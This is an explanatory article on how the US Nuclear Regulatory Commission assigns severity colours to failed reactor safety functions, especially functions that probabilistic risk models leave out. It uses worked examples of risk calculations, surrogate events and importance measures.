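# Rating the severity of a failed safety function that the risk model leaves out

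## How a failed safety function gets a severity rating

A nuclear power plant depends on many safety functions, which are jobs that equipment, people or software must do to prevent or limit an accident. For example, pumps must deliver cooling water, diesel generators must start when the outside grid fails, and operators must notice trouble and respond to it. Inspectors occasionally find that one of these functions had stopped working, sometimes for weeks, although no accident followed. The regulator then has to decide how serious the lapse was. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades such lapses by colour, from Green (least serious) through White and Yellow to Red (most serious).

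For most reactor safety equipment, the severity colour is based on a calculation. Analysts take a model of the plant's accident risks, mark the function as failed, and calculate how much the chance of damage to the reactor core rises. This works only if the model includes the function. Some functions, such as control room alarms, are left out, so analysts who want a number for the loss of an alarm have to change something else in the model, often the probability that operators make an error. How well this substitute can work depends on how the ordinary calculation turns a single failure into a colour.

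### The risk model

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the accidents a plant could have and calculating how often to expect each one. The analyst starts with initiating events, which are the disturbances that begin an accident sequence, such as a loss of outside power or a pipe break. Each initiating event is given a frequency per year.

The analyst draws an event tree for every initiating event. The tree forks at each function that could stop the disturbance from getting worse, with one branch for success and one for failure, and each path ends in either a safe state or core damage. To find the probability of a failure branch, the analyst builds a fault tree, a diagram of ANDs and ORs that traces the loss of a system to the individual faults that could cause it. For example, a system with two pumps and one shared valve fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks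 shut. The basic events at the bottom of the fault tree are the smallest failures with their own probabilities, such as pump A failing to start, the valve failing to open, or an operator omitting a step.

The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the failures along the path, with corrections where one failure makes another more likely. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) calls a model that goes as far as calculating the CDF a Level 1 PRA.

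The arithmetic is easier to see in an invented plant, far simpler than any real one. A disturbance occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. An automatic system responds to it and fails once in 1,000 demands. If it fails, operators can start a backup by hand, but they fail to do so with probability 0.01. Analysts use separate methods to estimate this last figure, which is a human error probability.

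| What happens after the disturbance | Calculation | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system works | 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.0999 | Safe |
| Automatic system fails, operators start the backup | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.000099 | Safe |
| Automatic system fails, operators fail too | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.000001 | Core damage |

The plant has one route to core damage, so its CDF is one in a million per year, which risk analysts write as 1E-6.

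Plant owners maintain PRAs of their own plants. The NRC keeps a separate set, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, one for each plant design and site, and runs them on a program called SAPHIRE. Their fault trees are generally less detailed than the owners', and they rely on industry-average data for equipment and human performance. The NRC reported in 2013 that about 80% of the SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the owners' figures, and that a few modelling assumptions explained some of the large gaps. A factor of two is tolerable for a rating scale whose steps are factors of ten. But two models can reach the same total from different contributions, so agreement on a plant's total is weaker evidence about any one component. Peer reviewers examined two of the models in 2009 and judged them an appropriate way to check the owner's PRA and raise questions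 about it. The NRC's research office went further and endorsed them for rating inspection findings.

### What enters the rating process

The Significance Determination Process (SDP) assigns a colour to an inspection finding. It is designed partly to make ratings objective. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* explains that using much the same decision logic from case to case leaves less room for individual staff members' value judgments. The current edition, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), took effect on 18 May 2026.

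A failed safety function gets a severity rating only if there is a performance deficiency, meaning that the owner failed to meet a requirement and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. If a pump does not work because the owner wrote a poor maintenance procedure, the procedure is the deficiency and the failed pump is the degraded condition it caused. The NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) requires the inspector to set out both, describe the condition factually without hypothetical failures, and show the logical link between them. The deficiency should usually be the proximate cause of the condition, which the staff can determine by reasonable assessment without a rigorous root cause study.

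A condition gets a colour only if a fault on the owner's side produced it, and the colour measures the risk from that condition. A dangerous condition that nobody could have foreseen gets no colour, but the NRC may deal with it by other means, such as a new rule or an order to modify plants already in operation.

Two filters follow. The first separates Minor deficiencies, which are not findings and receive no colour, from the rest. The 2026 edition changed this filter but not the evaluation of findings that might rank above Green. The NRC moved the test for "more than Minor" into the SDP documents from a neighbouring chapter of its inspection manual, and reconsidered the criteria that divide Minor from Green. This was part of an overhaul of inspection under a federal statute, the ADVANCE Act. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026) lists 25 documents that the agency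 reissued together on 30 April.

The second filter picks out findings that are plainly Green, so that analysts can spend their time on the others. In the NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020), an edition the agency has since replaced, inspectors did this by answering yes-or-no questions about how long a function was missing. A finding went on to a full calculation if one train of a system (one of its two or three redundant, parallel parts) was out for longer than the allowed outage time set in the plant's licence. The limit was 24 hours for two separate systems out at once, and three days for risk-significant equipment outside the licence's technical specifications.

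These limits were based on operating experience and judgment as well as calculation. In the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), the staff acknowledged that allowed outage times did not necessarily come from risk calculations, and relied on operating experience that shorter outages are generally harmless. Risk analysts set the 24-hour limit by judgment, with a check on SPAR models of two plants. The check showed that losing a diesel generator together with a cooling-water pump in the other division could pass the Green limit in only three days. The staff also tested the original questions on the significant near-accidents of 1996. Thirteen had happened at power, seven involving an initiating event and six a missing safety system, and the questions flagged all thirteen for further evaluation.

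The test was small, and the staff did not repeat it as the questions changed because they judged that the questions had not changed enough. The 1996 cases were listed because of a risk calculation, so testing the questions on them could not show how the questions treat a function that the risk models leave out. However, the NRC reserved the right to calculate the risk of any finding that screened to Green but still looked worrying.

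### Calculating the rise in risk

A finding that the filters don't screen out usually goes to an Inspection Finding Review Board, where managers agree on what the deficiency was and how to evaluate it. A senior reactor analyst, an NRC specialist in PRA, then does a detailed risk evaluation using the plant's SPAR model.

The analyst first decides how badly the equipment failed. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for this work, distinguishes three degrees of failure. If the equipment needed repair or replacement before it could work again, the analyst sets the matching basic event to TRUE, so that the model treats the failure as certain. If the equipment was in a weakened state, the analyst can instead raise its failure probability or require more of the remaining equipment to work. A fault that was only beginning to develop may require no change to the model.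 A pump that delivers 500 gallons a minute breaches a licence requirement of 600, but if 500 is enough to cool the core, the analyst does not model the pump as failed. Likewise, a diesel generator that picks up its loads in 20 seconds rather than the required 10 is not modelled as failed if 20 seconds is soon enough.

With the basic event changed, the model gives a new and higher CDF. The rating uses the difference between this figure and the ordinary one, scaled to the time the failure lasted:

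ΔCDF = (CDF with the failure − baseline CDF) × (exposure time in years)

The calculation subtracts the risk a plant carries even when its owner does everything properly, such as the risk from random pump failures and storms that bring down power lines. The NRC wants the rating to capture only the risk that deficient performance added. Without the subtraction, a well-run plant of an older and riskier design would score worse than a newer one for the same lapse. For the same reason, if a second train happened to be out for unrelated planned maintenance while the first was broken, the SDP calculation gives that overlap no separate weight.

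Exposure time is the period in which the equipment could not do the job that the PRA assigns to it, including the time for repair. Its end is usually easy to date and its beginning is often obscure, because standby equipment can break silently and stay broken until somebody next tries to use it. Analysts write *t* for the interval between the last time the equipment worked and the discovery that it did not. The NRC handbook gives rules for how much of *t* to count:

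- The whole of *t*, plus repair time, if the failure happened as the equipment was last used, for example because a worker left a valve in the wrong position afterwards. The same rule applies if the owner cannot work out how the failure came about.
- Half of *t*, plus repair time, if the failure could have come at any moment in the interval, as with corrosion or general wear.

An owner who cannot explain a failure therefore gets roughly double the exposure time of one who can show that it came from gradual corrosion. For equipment that wears only while it runs, the analyst counts running hours. In one example from the handbook, a plant tested a component for four hours every month, and it broke down after 36 hours of accumulated running. The PRA requires the component to run for 24 hours after an accident. The last 24 hours of testing before the breakdown covered six months, and during that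 time the component could no longer have run for a full 24 hours, so the exposure time is six months.

Plant shutdowns do not normally count toward the duration of the failure. The duration usually has a ceiling of one year, even for a design error present since construction, so a twenty-year-old defect produces the same number as a twelve-month-old one. The analyst should mention the longer history as a qualitative factor.

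### From a number to a colour

The table below gives the thresholds in the current edition. Its third column uses a companion measure, the large early release frequency (LERF), which covers only accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

| Colour | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | The NRC's description, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1E-6 or less | 1E-7 or less | Safety objectives fully met |
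| White | Above 1E-6, up to 1E-5 | Above 1E-7, up to 1E-6 | Acceptable, outside the normal range of risk; minimal loss of margin |
| Yellow | Above 1E-5, up to 1E-4 | Above 1E-6, up to 1E-5 | Still acceptable; significant loss of margin |
| Red | Above 1E-4 | Above 1E-5 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of margin |

Suppose a maintenance error disables the automatic system at the example plant for 30 days. The system's failure probability rises from 0.001 to 1, and the CDF becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.01, or 1E-3 a year. Subtracting the baseline of 1E-6 leaves 9.99E-4. Thirty days is 0.082 of a year, so ΔCDF is about 8.2E-5, and the finding is Yellow.

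The 30-day exposure time is as open to question as the probabilities. Suppose the system last passed a test 58 days before the discovery and the repair took one day. If gradual corrosion caused the failure, the exposure time is half of the 58 days plus the day of repair, or 30 days, and the finding is Yellow as above. If the cause remains unknown, the exposure time is the full 58 days plus the day of repair, or 59 days, which raises ΔCDF to about 1.6E-4 and makes the finding Red. At this plant, the finding would change from Green to White after about nine hours of exposure, to Yellow in less than four days, and to Red after about 36 days.

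The colour assigned to a lost safety function depends mostly on the reliability of whatever protection remains, which at this plant is the operators. ΔCDF is proportional to their failure probability of 0.01. If that probability were 0.1, the same 30 days would be Red, at 8.2E-4, and if it were 0.001, they would be White, at 8.2E-6. The automatic system's original reliability has little effect, because the calculation replaces its failure probability with 1 in any case. If the system had been ten times less reliable to begin with, ΔCDF would fall only from 8.2E-5 to 8.1E-5.

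### The panel and the final colour

A calculated ΔCDF is a recommendation. The NRC classifies the SDP as "risk-informed", meaning that its decisions take in qualitative evidence as well as the numbers, whereas "risk-based" decisions use the numbers alone. A second risk analyst has at least five working days to review the evaluation and checks whether the main assumptions are reasonable, how uncertainty was treated and whether the evaluation is consistent with past cases.

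A panel of managers must then vote before any finding can officially become White, Yellow or Red. Under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), the panel has four voting members: a sponsor from the office responsible for the finding, a representative of the inspection programme, a technical representative from headquarters, and a representative of the Office of Enforcement. They need consensus, which the agency defines as general acceptance by all four rather than unanimity. If they cannot reach it, each circulates a one-page statement of the disagreement and they meet again, typically within two weeks. If they still cannot reach consensus, the matter goes to their superiors.

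The panel's first decision is preliminary. If the staff lack information that could move the result across several thresholds, the panel can call the finding "greater than Green" without choosing a colour, and the letter to the owner must identify the information needed to choose one. If the risk tools do not suit the finding, the staff may use the qualitative criteria in Appendix M instead, usually only after a planning panel has approved their use.

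The owner can respond in writing or at a public conference. If the owner accepts a preliminary White, Yellow or Red and the staff propose no change, that colour becomes final. Changing it to another colour above Green requires another panel, though reducing it to Green normally does not. The NRC aims to issue the final determination within 255 days of identifying the issue, and the owner can appeal it.

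### What each colour leads to

A Green finding does not by itself bring the plant closer scrutiny, though the owner must still comply with the requirement it broke. White, Yellow and Red findings count towards the plant's place in the Action Matrix, a table with columns of increasing regulatory attention. Under the assessment programme that the NRC (2026) reissued in May, its regional offices review every plant each quarter and place it in a column based on its findings and the performance indicators its owner reports. More severe findings count for more, and several less severe ones can together move a plant to a column with greater attention.

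The second column means additional inspection and corrective action. Five of the 95 operating US reactors were in this column for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category For 2025*). In its 2024 edition, the NRC named the third column Degraded Performance, the fourth Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone and the fifth Unacceptable Performance. A cornerstone is one of seven areas of safety and security that the agency inspects. For a plant in the fourth column, the staff must consider every quarter whether to bring in senior management, move the plant to a special oversight regime or declare its performance unacceptable. In May, the NRC (2026) revised the criteria for entering the second, third and fourth columns, so older accounts of how many White or Yellow findings put a plant in each column are out of date.

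### Events without a performance deficiency

The NRC runs a second programme that uses the same models, the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program. It measures how close an operating event came to core damage, regardless of whether anyone was to blame. Its analysts have studied more than 900 of these events, called precursors, dating back to 1969. The 1996 cases that the staff used to test the screening questions came from this programme.

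Because the ASP Program does not require a performance deficiency, its analyses can combine failures that the SDP must assess separately. The NRC handbook gives the example of two trains that fail for unrelated reasons and are both out of service for part of the time. An SDP analyst may combine the failures only if the same deficiency caused both, whereas an ASP analyst adds up every segment of the period, including the overlap.

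The difference can be large. Suppose lightning had also disabled the backup at the invented plant for ten of the 30 days without the automatic system, through no fault of the owner. The SDP figure would stay at 8.2E-5, since only the maintenance error counts. An ASP analyst would count 20 days with only the automatic system out and ten days with both out. During those ten days, any disturbance would lead straight to core damage, and disturbances occur at a rate of 0.1 a year. The added probability of core damage over the 30 days would be about 2.8E-3, some 34 times the SDP figure, and nearly all of it would come from the ten days with both systems out.

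## Why some safety functions are missing from the risk model

A PRA that included every possible disturbance and every way each part can fail would be too large to use. Analysts therefore group similar events, drop minor ones and leave some kinds of accident for separate study. An omitted function is a safety function that no basic event in the model represents. The reason for the omission matters to a severity rating because it determines whether the model's figures give an upper limit on the risk of losing the function.

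### Functions given no credit

Analysts "credit" a system when they let it prevent core damage in the model, and they sometimes withhold credit from equipment that works. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of main feedwater, the system that supplies the water a plant turns into steam. Some PRAs give it no credit after any disturbance to normal operation. Fire models also leave out working systems, because analysts must find out where a system's cables run before they can credit it.

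If challenges occur *f* times a year, the barriers in the model all fail with probability *q*, and the omitted barrier fails independently with probability *b*, then the true frequency of core damage is *fqb*, because core damage requires every barrier to fail. The model leaves out one barrier, so it gives a frequency of *fq*.

At the invented plant of the previous section, *f* is 0.1, *q* is 0.001 for the automatic system and *b* is 0.01 for the operators who start the backup by hand. Suppose the analysts had given the operators no credit, and the plant then lost the backup:

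| | Function working | Function lost | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual plant | *fqb* = 1E-6 | *fq* = 1E-4 | *fq*(1 − *b*) = 9.9E-5 |
| Model without the function | *fq* = 1E-4 | *fq* = 1E-4 | 0 |

The model shows no change, which would make the finding Green. The true change is 9.9E-5 over a full year, just below the Red threshold, and 8.1E-6 over 30 days, which is White.

The model still gives an upper bound. Since 1 − *b* cannot exceed 1, the true change cannot exceed *fq*, the model's baseline for those sequences. An analyst can multiply that baseline by the exposure time to get the bound without knowing *b*. Here, a loss of up to 3.6 days must be Green, and a loss of 30 days can be no worse than White. The bound holds only if *f* and *q* are correct and losing the omitted function does not change either of them.

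Withholding credit also makes the ratings of other failures too high. If the automatic system fails for 30 days, the model without the operators gives a ΔCDF of about 8.2E-3 (Red) instead of 8.2E-5 (Yellow). The model overstates the ΔCDF from losing any other barrier in the sequence by a factor of 1/*b*, which is 100 in this case.

### Functions taken for granted

An analyst can also leave a function out of the list of events but assume its success when estimating another number. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) describes a PRA that the NRC commissioned for the used-fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. In estimating human performance, the analysts assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F. That estimate depended on a thermometer, but the model had no basic event for one. According to Lochbaum, one of two people who wrote to the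 agency about the case in 1994, the plant had no temperature instruments for the workers to use. He estimated that the assumption lowered the calculated probability of an accident by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100.

In such a case, losing the omitted function makes a modelled barrier worse. If the barrier fails with probability *q* when the function works and with a higher probability *r* when it doesn't, the true frequency is *f*[(1 − *b*)*q* + *br*] before the loss and *fr* after it. The change is therefore

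*f*(1 − *b*)(*r* − *q*)

Nothing ties *r* to the model's baseline of *fq*. With the same values for *f*, *q* and *b*, the baseline is 1E-4 a year. If the loss makes the barrier ten times more likely to fail, the true change is 8.9E-4 a year, about nine times the supposed ceiling. The change is 98 times the ceiling if failure becomes 100 times more likely, and 989 times if failure becomes certain. The only limit is *f*, the frequency of the challenges.

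An analyst can therefore call a Red finding White by treating a function the model takes for granted as one it gives no credit. Checking how *q* was derived can tell the two apart, and this is often possible for human errors in the NRC's models. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010), the manual for each SPAR model lists the levels of the performance shaping factors behind its human error probabilities. These factors are conditions, such as stress or display quality, that raise or lower the chance of a mistake.

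The largest function that analysts take for granted is probably the strength of the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container around the core. The NRC calls it an underlying assumption in most PRA models. If the vessel broke open, water would pour out faster than all the emergency pumps together could replace it, so the model's failure probabilities for those pumps are relevant only while the vessel is intact. For findings about the limits that protect the vessel against fracture, the NRC consults its materials specialists and uses the qualitative criteria in Appendix M.

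### Functions screened out as minor

Analysts omit some items from the risk model because those items add almost nothing to the total risk. Drouin and colleagues allow an analyst to leave a component out of a system if another component whose failure has the same effect on the system is at least 100 times more likely to fail. The analyst may also leave out whole accident sequences if each contributes less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard and together they contribute less than 5%.

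These tests keep the baseline accurate, but they depend on how unlikely an item is to fail, whereas a severity rating starts from an item that has already failed. Suppose the automatic system at the invented plant contains a valve that sticks once in 100,000 demands. Leaving it out lowers the plant's CDF by only 1%. But if the valve is stuck for 30 days, the whole system is unavailable and the finding is Yellow, the same as if a large pump had broken. This omission is usually easy to work around, because the analyst can fail another component in the model that has the same effect.

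Screening out whole hazards is riskier, and the risk depends largely on the reason for doing it. An analyst may drop an initiating event because its frequency is below 1E-8 a year. Losing a barrier against such an event cannot add more than 1E-8 a year to the CDF, so the finding stays Green, unless the barrier kept the event rare. But an analyst may also drop a hazard because a barrier stops it. Drouin and colleagues warn about tornadoes that analysts have screened out because the plant has barriers against flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, the reason for ignoring tornadoes no longer holds, and the model has no tornado sequence to account for the loss.

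### Accidents outside the model

Some models cover only accidents that start inside the plant while it is producing power. They may leave out earthquakes and accidents during refuelling or other shutdowns. PRAs generally leave out deliberate attacks. The NRC has separate volumes of guidance for shutdown accidents and for hazards such as earthquakes, fires and floods, so a function missing from one model may appear in another.

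The NRC's 2020 technical basis sent findings about used-fuel pool cooling, water level and fuel handling to Appendix M because the agency had no probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models of the pools. A finding that concerned only the pool instruments required after the 2011 Fukushima accident was instead rated Green without any calculation, because most PRAs do not model those instruments and the staff expected no effect on core damage frequency (CDF). That expectation is reasonable, but CDF counts only damage to fuel in the reactor core, so it would not rise even if fuel in the pool overheated.

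Suppose *f*, *q* and *b* describe an accident that can happen only during shutdown. Losing the omitted function still raises the true risk by 9.9E-5 a year, but the at-power model's baseline for that accident is zero, so the baseline can't serve as an upper bound on the increase. The analyst also can't use a surrogate, meaning an event already in the model that is changed to represent the loss. Changing a basic event alters only the sequences that contain it, and the at-power model has no sequences for this accident. For example, raising the probability of an operator error at full power would measure the risk of a different accident.

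### Effects nobody knows how to model

PRAs typically omit ageing and the quality of a plant's management because analysts have not agreed on how to represent them. This is partly because these influences can affect several parts of the calculation. Bad management, for example, can make disturbances more frequent, maintenance worse and operators slower. If it doubled *f*, *q* and *b* at the invented plant, the CDF would rise eightfold, from 1E-6 to 8E-6, even though no individual part had failed, and an inspector would have no basic event to change.

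Design errors raise a similar problem because they can defeat several barriers that the model treats as largely separate. For example, a pump that is the wrong size for its job will fail whenever the plant needs it, and so will an identical backup pump.

### Completeness uncertainty

Drouin and colleagues place these gaps within a wider scheme. They separate the randomness of events, such as when a pump will break, from the limits of what analysts know, and they divide the latter into three types:

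- Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of a number in the model, such as a human error probability.
- Model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent something in several ways and none is clearly best, such as how the seals of a coolant pump behave without cooling.
- Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model does not contain.

A missing earthquake model is a known gap, but it is uncertain how far the calculated risk is from the true risk. Other contributors may be missing because nobody has recognized them. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, by Drouin and colleagues, offers methods of analysis only for the known gaps. The 2017 version revises a 2009 edition, and the NRC's web page still listed it as the latest in August 2026.

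The guidance mostly concerns plant owners who want the NRC to approve a change. An owner whose PRA lacks something relevant can add it, narrow the request so that the gap no longer matters, or show by a separate analysis that the missing item is too small to affect the decision. For instance, an owner without a shutdown PRA can narrow the request to equipment that plays no part in shutdown safety. An inspector rating a failed safety function can't narrow the scope this way, because the failure has already happened and its effects are fixed. The inspector can only add the missing item to the PRA or estimate its size separately.

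Drouin and colleagues call a separate estimate bounding only if it assumes both the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood of that outcome. For operator actions, this means setting the human error probability to 1. A high probability below 1 makes the estimate conservative, so it should exceed the best estimate but is not guaranteed to be an upper limit.

Even a bounding estimate can be too low if it leaves out a worse outcome. For example, Drouin and colleagues explain that an analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches across would not be bounding if a smaller or larger break could do more harm. They also ask for stronger evidence when the calculated risk is close to a decision threshold. An estimate that is too high can make a minor contributor look important and hide the ones that matter.

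### Adding the missing function to the model

The most direct remedy is to give the omitted function its own basic event. The analyst then has to estimate *b*, add the event to the right fault trees or event trees, and identify what the function shares with the barriers already in the model. For example, if the backup and the automatic system draw power from the same battery, multiplying *q* by *b* understates the risk.

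The NRC has a checklist for analysts who want to credit a newly added way of preventing core damage. Engineering analysis or a test must have shown that it would work throughout the accident. The plant must already have had procedures and operator training for it when the event occurred. Conditions such as heat or flooding must not prevent people from carrying it out, and the power supplies and instruments it needs must be available. These checks stop an analyst from lowering the severity of a finding by crediting a response that plant staff would have had to improvise.

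The 2010 handbook reserves all but the simplest changes for the developers of the SPAR models or for advanced PRA practitioners, who must review the model after each change. Among other things, they check that it matches the plant as built and operated, and they look for basic events that are undeveloped or left over from past analyses, with settings such as "IGNORE". A SPAR model can contain such events, so finding a function's name in the model does not prove that the calculation includes it. The NRC prefaced its checklists with a warning that passing them proves only that a system has passed them, which it took from a 1990 Oracle text.

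Adding detail to an existing model usually takes less work than adding a hazard or a shutdown state. If a missing hazard matters to an owner's application and the NRC has endorsed a PRA standard for it, the owner must build that part of the model to the standard. Idaho National Laboratory updates the NRC's own models, typically 10 to 12 a year, and can make extra changes when an analyst needs them to finish a severity rating.

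When the NRC staff added FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that US plants acquired after Fukushima to cope with a long loss of power, to the SPAR models, the calculated risk from internal events changed by up to about 8.7E-6 a year. In the algebra above, this change is *fq* − *fqb*, or *fq*(1 − *b*), which is also the yearly rise in risk from losing the function. The staff doubled the figure to allow for fires, floods, high winds and earthquakes. Earlier evaluations had generally shown this rule of thumb to be slightly too high. At 1.74E-5 a year, a lost FLEX function reaches the Green limit of 1E-6 in 21 days, and the staff adopted 21 days as the point at which a finding needs a detailed risk evaluation.

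### The case against relying on incomplete models

Lochbaum, then the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the omissions make PRA results misleading. He said analysts assume that plants always meet safety requirements, have no design errors and do not age, that reactor vessels cannot break, that workers make few serious mistakes, and that core damage is the only danger. He compared these assumptions with operating records. Owners reported more than a thousand violations every year from 1987 to 1997, and 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. In 1986, a pipe that had worn thin burst at a Virginia plant and killed four workers.

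Lochbaum also tested one reliability figure. The owner of Susquehanna had calculated that the standby liquid control system, a backup for stopping the nuclear reaction, would fail once in 16,666 demands. If that were true of all 35 US reactors of the same general type, their routine tests should have revealed one failure every 40 to 119 years. He found three reports between December 1996 and August 1998, one of them about a system that had been useless for at least 13 years. The comparison is only suggestive, because it applies one owner's estimate to every plant, and because in two of the reports the pumps were "inoperable", a licensing term that can cover equipment that would still have worked.

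Some of the criticism was about inconsistency. The Callaway and Wolf Creek plants were built from the same blueprints, yet their owners' PRAs differed by a factor of 20 on the chance of core damage from a small pipe break. At the time, the NRC had neither written nor endorsed a standard for PRAs. It has since endorsed one from two engineering societies, but a common standard can make two models agree without adding what both leave out. The NRC's later documents largely support Lochbaum's criticism of the omissions. Ageing was still typically missing in 2017, and the strength of the vessel was still an assumption in 2020.

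Lochbaum concluded that each of these assumptions makes accidents look less likely than they are. That is plausible for the ones he listed, but withholding credit for a safety function makes accidents look more likely, and Drouin and colleagues expect simplifications generally to overstate risk somewhat. Nobody has measured the net effect. In a 1998 guide that Lochbaum quotes, the NRC described the size of an unanalysed contribution as difficult, if not impossible, to estimate.

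This problem affects severity ratings less than it affects the totals. When the analyst subtracts the baseline, an omitted risk cancels out if the failure does not affect it. Leaving out vessel rupture therefore does not change the rating of a broken pump, but a hidden design error in the remaining barrier does. At the invented plant, if the backup is ten times less reliable than the model assumes, the rating for a 30-day loss of the automatic system rises from Yellow to Red.

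At a public briefing in January 1999, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, asked how the agency dealt with design errors. Ashok Thadani, its head of research, conceded that their absence from PRAs was "a recognized weakness". He defended the omission by arguing that a plant either has a design problem or does not, so probability is the wrong tool. This defence is weak, since analysts already use probabilities to express what they do not know about a plant. The greater obstacle is practical, because a count of errors across the industry does not show which barrier at a particular plant contains one, or how many barriers share it.

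Supporters of risk-informed regulation reply more broadly that no decision should rest on the PRA alone. The NRC's 1995 policy was to use PRA alongside its traditional engineering rules and in support of defence in depth, which means providing several layers of protection. Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins to cover contributors to risk that nobody has recognized, and on monitoring and corrective action to catch problems after a decision.

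Lochbaum objected that the NRC was using PRAs to reduce those same margins. For example, it had allowed the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. If the margins exist to cover what a PRA omits, a PRA result is poor evidence that a plant needs less margin. He wanted the NRC to postpone further reductions until owners had corrected their PRAs. The agency can postpone a decision on an owner's request, but once inspectors have found a failed safety function, it has to choose a colour even if the model omits that function.

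## Using an event already in the model as a stand-in

A model may have a basic event for a pump but none for the sensor that starts it. If the sensor breaks, the analyst can use the pump's failure as a surrogate, because the pump won't run without a start signal.

### Choosing the surrogate

The analyst first writes down which equipment or people relied on the lost function, after which disturbances they needed it, and what would have happened without it. The analyst then looks for the accident sequences in which the loss would have mattered. The NRC's generic model of a pressurized-water reactor has 2,144 sequences and 3,689 basic events, according to *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation*, a training course for the agency by Smith, Kelly and colleagues (2016). Analysts therefore rely on lists of minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause core damage after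 a given disturbance. The analyst looks for an event that all the affected sequences share, changes it to represent the loss, and recalculates the CDF.

Some models contain events that work well as stand-ins. *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues, 2022) describes a generic model that the Spanish nuclear regulator built with a Madrid university. The model represents the failure to generate an automatic start signal as a single event, without detailing the sensors and circuits behind it. An analyst can set that event to TRUE if any essential part of the circuit breaks. The model also leaves control room panels, levers and switches out of its events for manual actions. The nearest stand-in for a broken switch is therefore the event in which operators fail to perform the action that needs the switch.

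Other events in the model may have to change at the same time. Herrero-Otero, Meléndez and colleagues (2022), in *Application Of The Generic And Specific SPAR-CSN Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, analysed an incident in which a plant lost outside power while a steam-driven cooling pump was being tested. They added an event with a probability of 1 for the test and another for the operators failing to restart the pump. They also set the model's ordinary event for pump testing to FALSE, which avoided counting the same outage twice. Similarly, if the model lets operators restart a failed pump, an analyst using a surrogate must decide whether they could still do so when the real fault is in a sensor.

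The last step is to check that the cut sets that grew make sense. If they involve accidents in which the lost function had no part, the analyst has chosen the wrong surrogate. The leading cut sets may be unrelated to the failure. In another of the Spanish examples, a steam-driven pump failed after the reactor had shut down automatically, and the probability of core damage given the shutdown rose from 1.09E-5 to 1.22E-5. Two cut sets made up 79% of the new total, but both consisted entirely of operator errors and would have been just as likely with the pump working.

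### Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth

Two standard measures show how much an event matters before anyone runs a full analysis. Birnbaum importance is the change in CDF per unit change in an event's probability. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the CDF rises in a straight line with the event's probability, so Birnbaum importance equals the CDF with the event certain minus the CDF with the event impossible. The severity figure follows directly:

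ΔCDF = Birnbaum importance × (new probability − old probability) × (exposure time in years)

Risk achievement worth is the CDF with the event certain, divided by the baseline CDF. For a complete failure, it leads to the same answer by another route:

ΔCDF = (risk achievement worth − 1) × baseline CDF × (exposure time in years)

At the invented plant, where a disturbance occurs 0.1 times a year and the baseline CDF is 1E-6, the figures are:

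| Event | Birnbaum importance (per year) | Risk achievement worth | ΔCDF for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system fails | 1E-3 | 1,000 | 8.2E-5 (Yellow) |
| Operators fail to start the backup | 1E-4 | 100 | 8.1E-6 (White) |

The automatic system has the higher Birnbaum importance because the operators who back it up are less reliable than it is. Risk achievement worth is relative to the plant's baseline, so it cannot determine a colour by itself. A worth of 100 means an increase in CDF of about 1E-4 per year at a plant with a baseline CDF of 1E-6, and about 1E-3 per year at a plant with a baseline of 1E-5.

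Plant owners also use these measures for other purposes. A 2005 revision of guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, allowed them to use Birnbaum values to exclude circuit breakers from one kind of reliability monitoring (NEI 2005, summary of changes).

Software often calculates both measures from an existing list of cut sets. That list omits combinations that were too improbable to matter while the event was unlikely, but some of them become important once the event is certain. Solving the model again with the event set to TRUE is therefore safer.

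### Surrogates other than human error

If the lost function helped people, the usual surrogate is a higher human error probability. Otherwise, the analyst has four main options.

**Failing the supported equipment.** This suits a function that the equipment cannot work without, such as a start signal. The event's probability *p* rises to 1:

ΔCDF = Birnbaum importance × (1 − *p*) × (exposure time in years)

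**Raising the frequency of an initiating event.** Some functions stop disturbances from happening at all. If losing one raises the frequency from *f* to *g*, and *C* is the probability of core damage once the disturbance has occurred, then:

ΔCDF = (*g* − *f*) × *C* × (exposure time in years)

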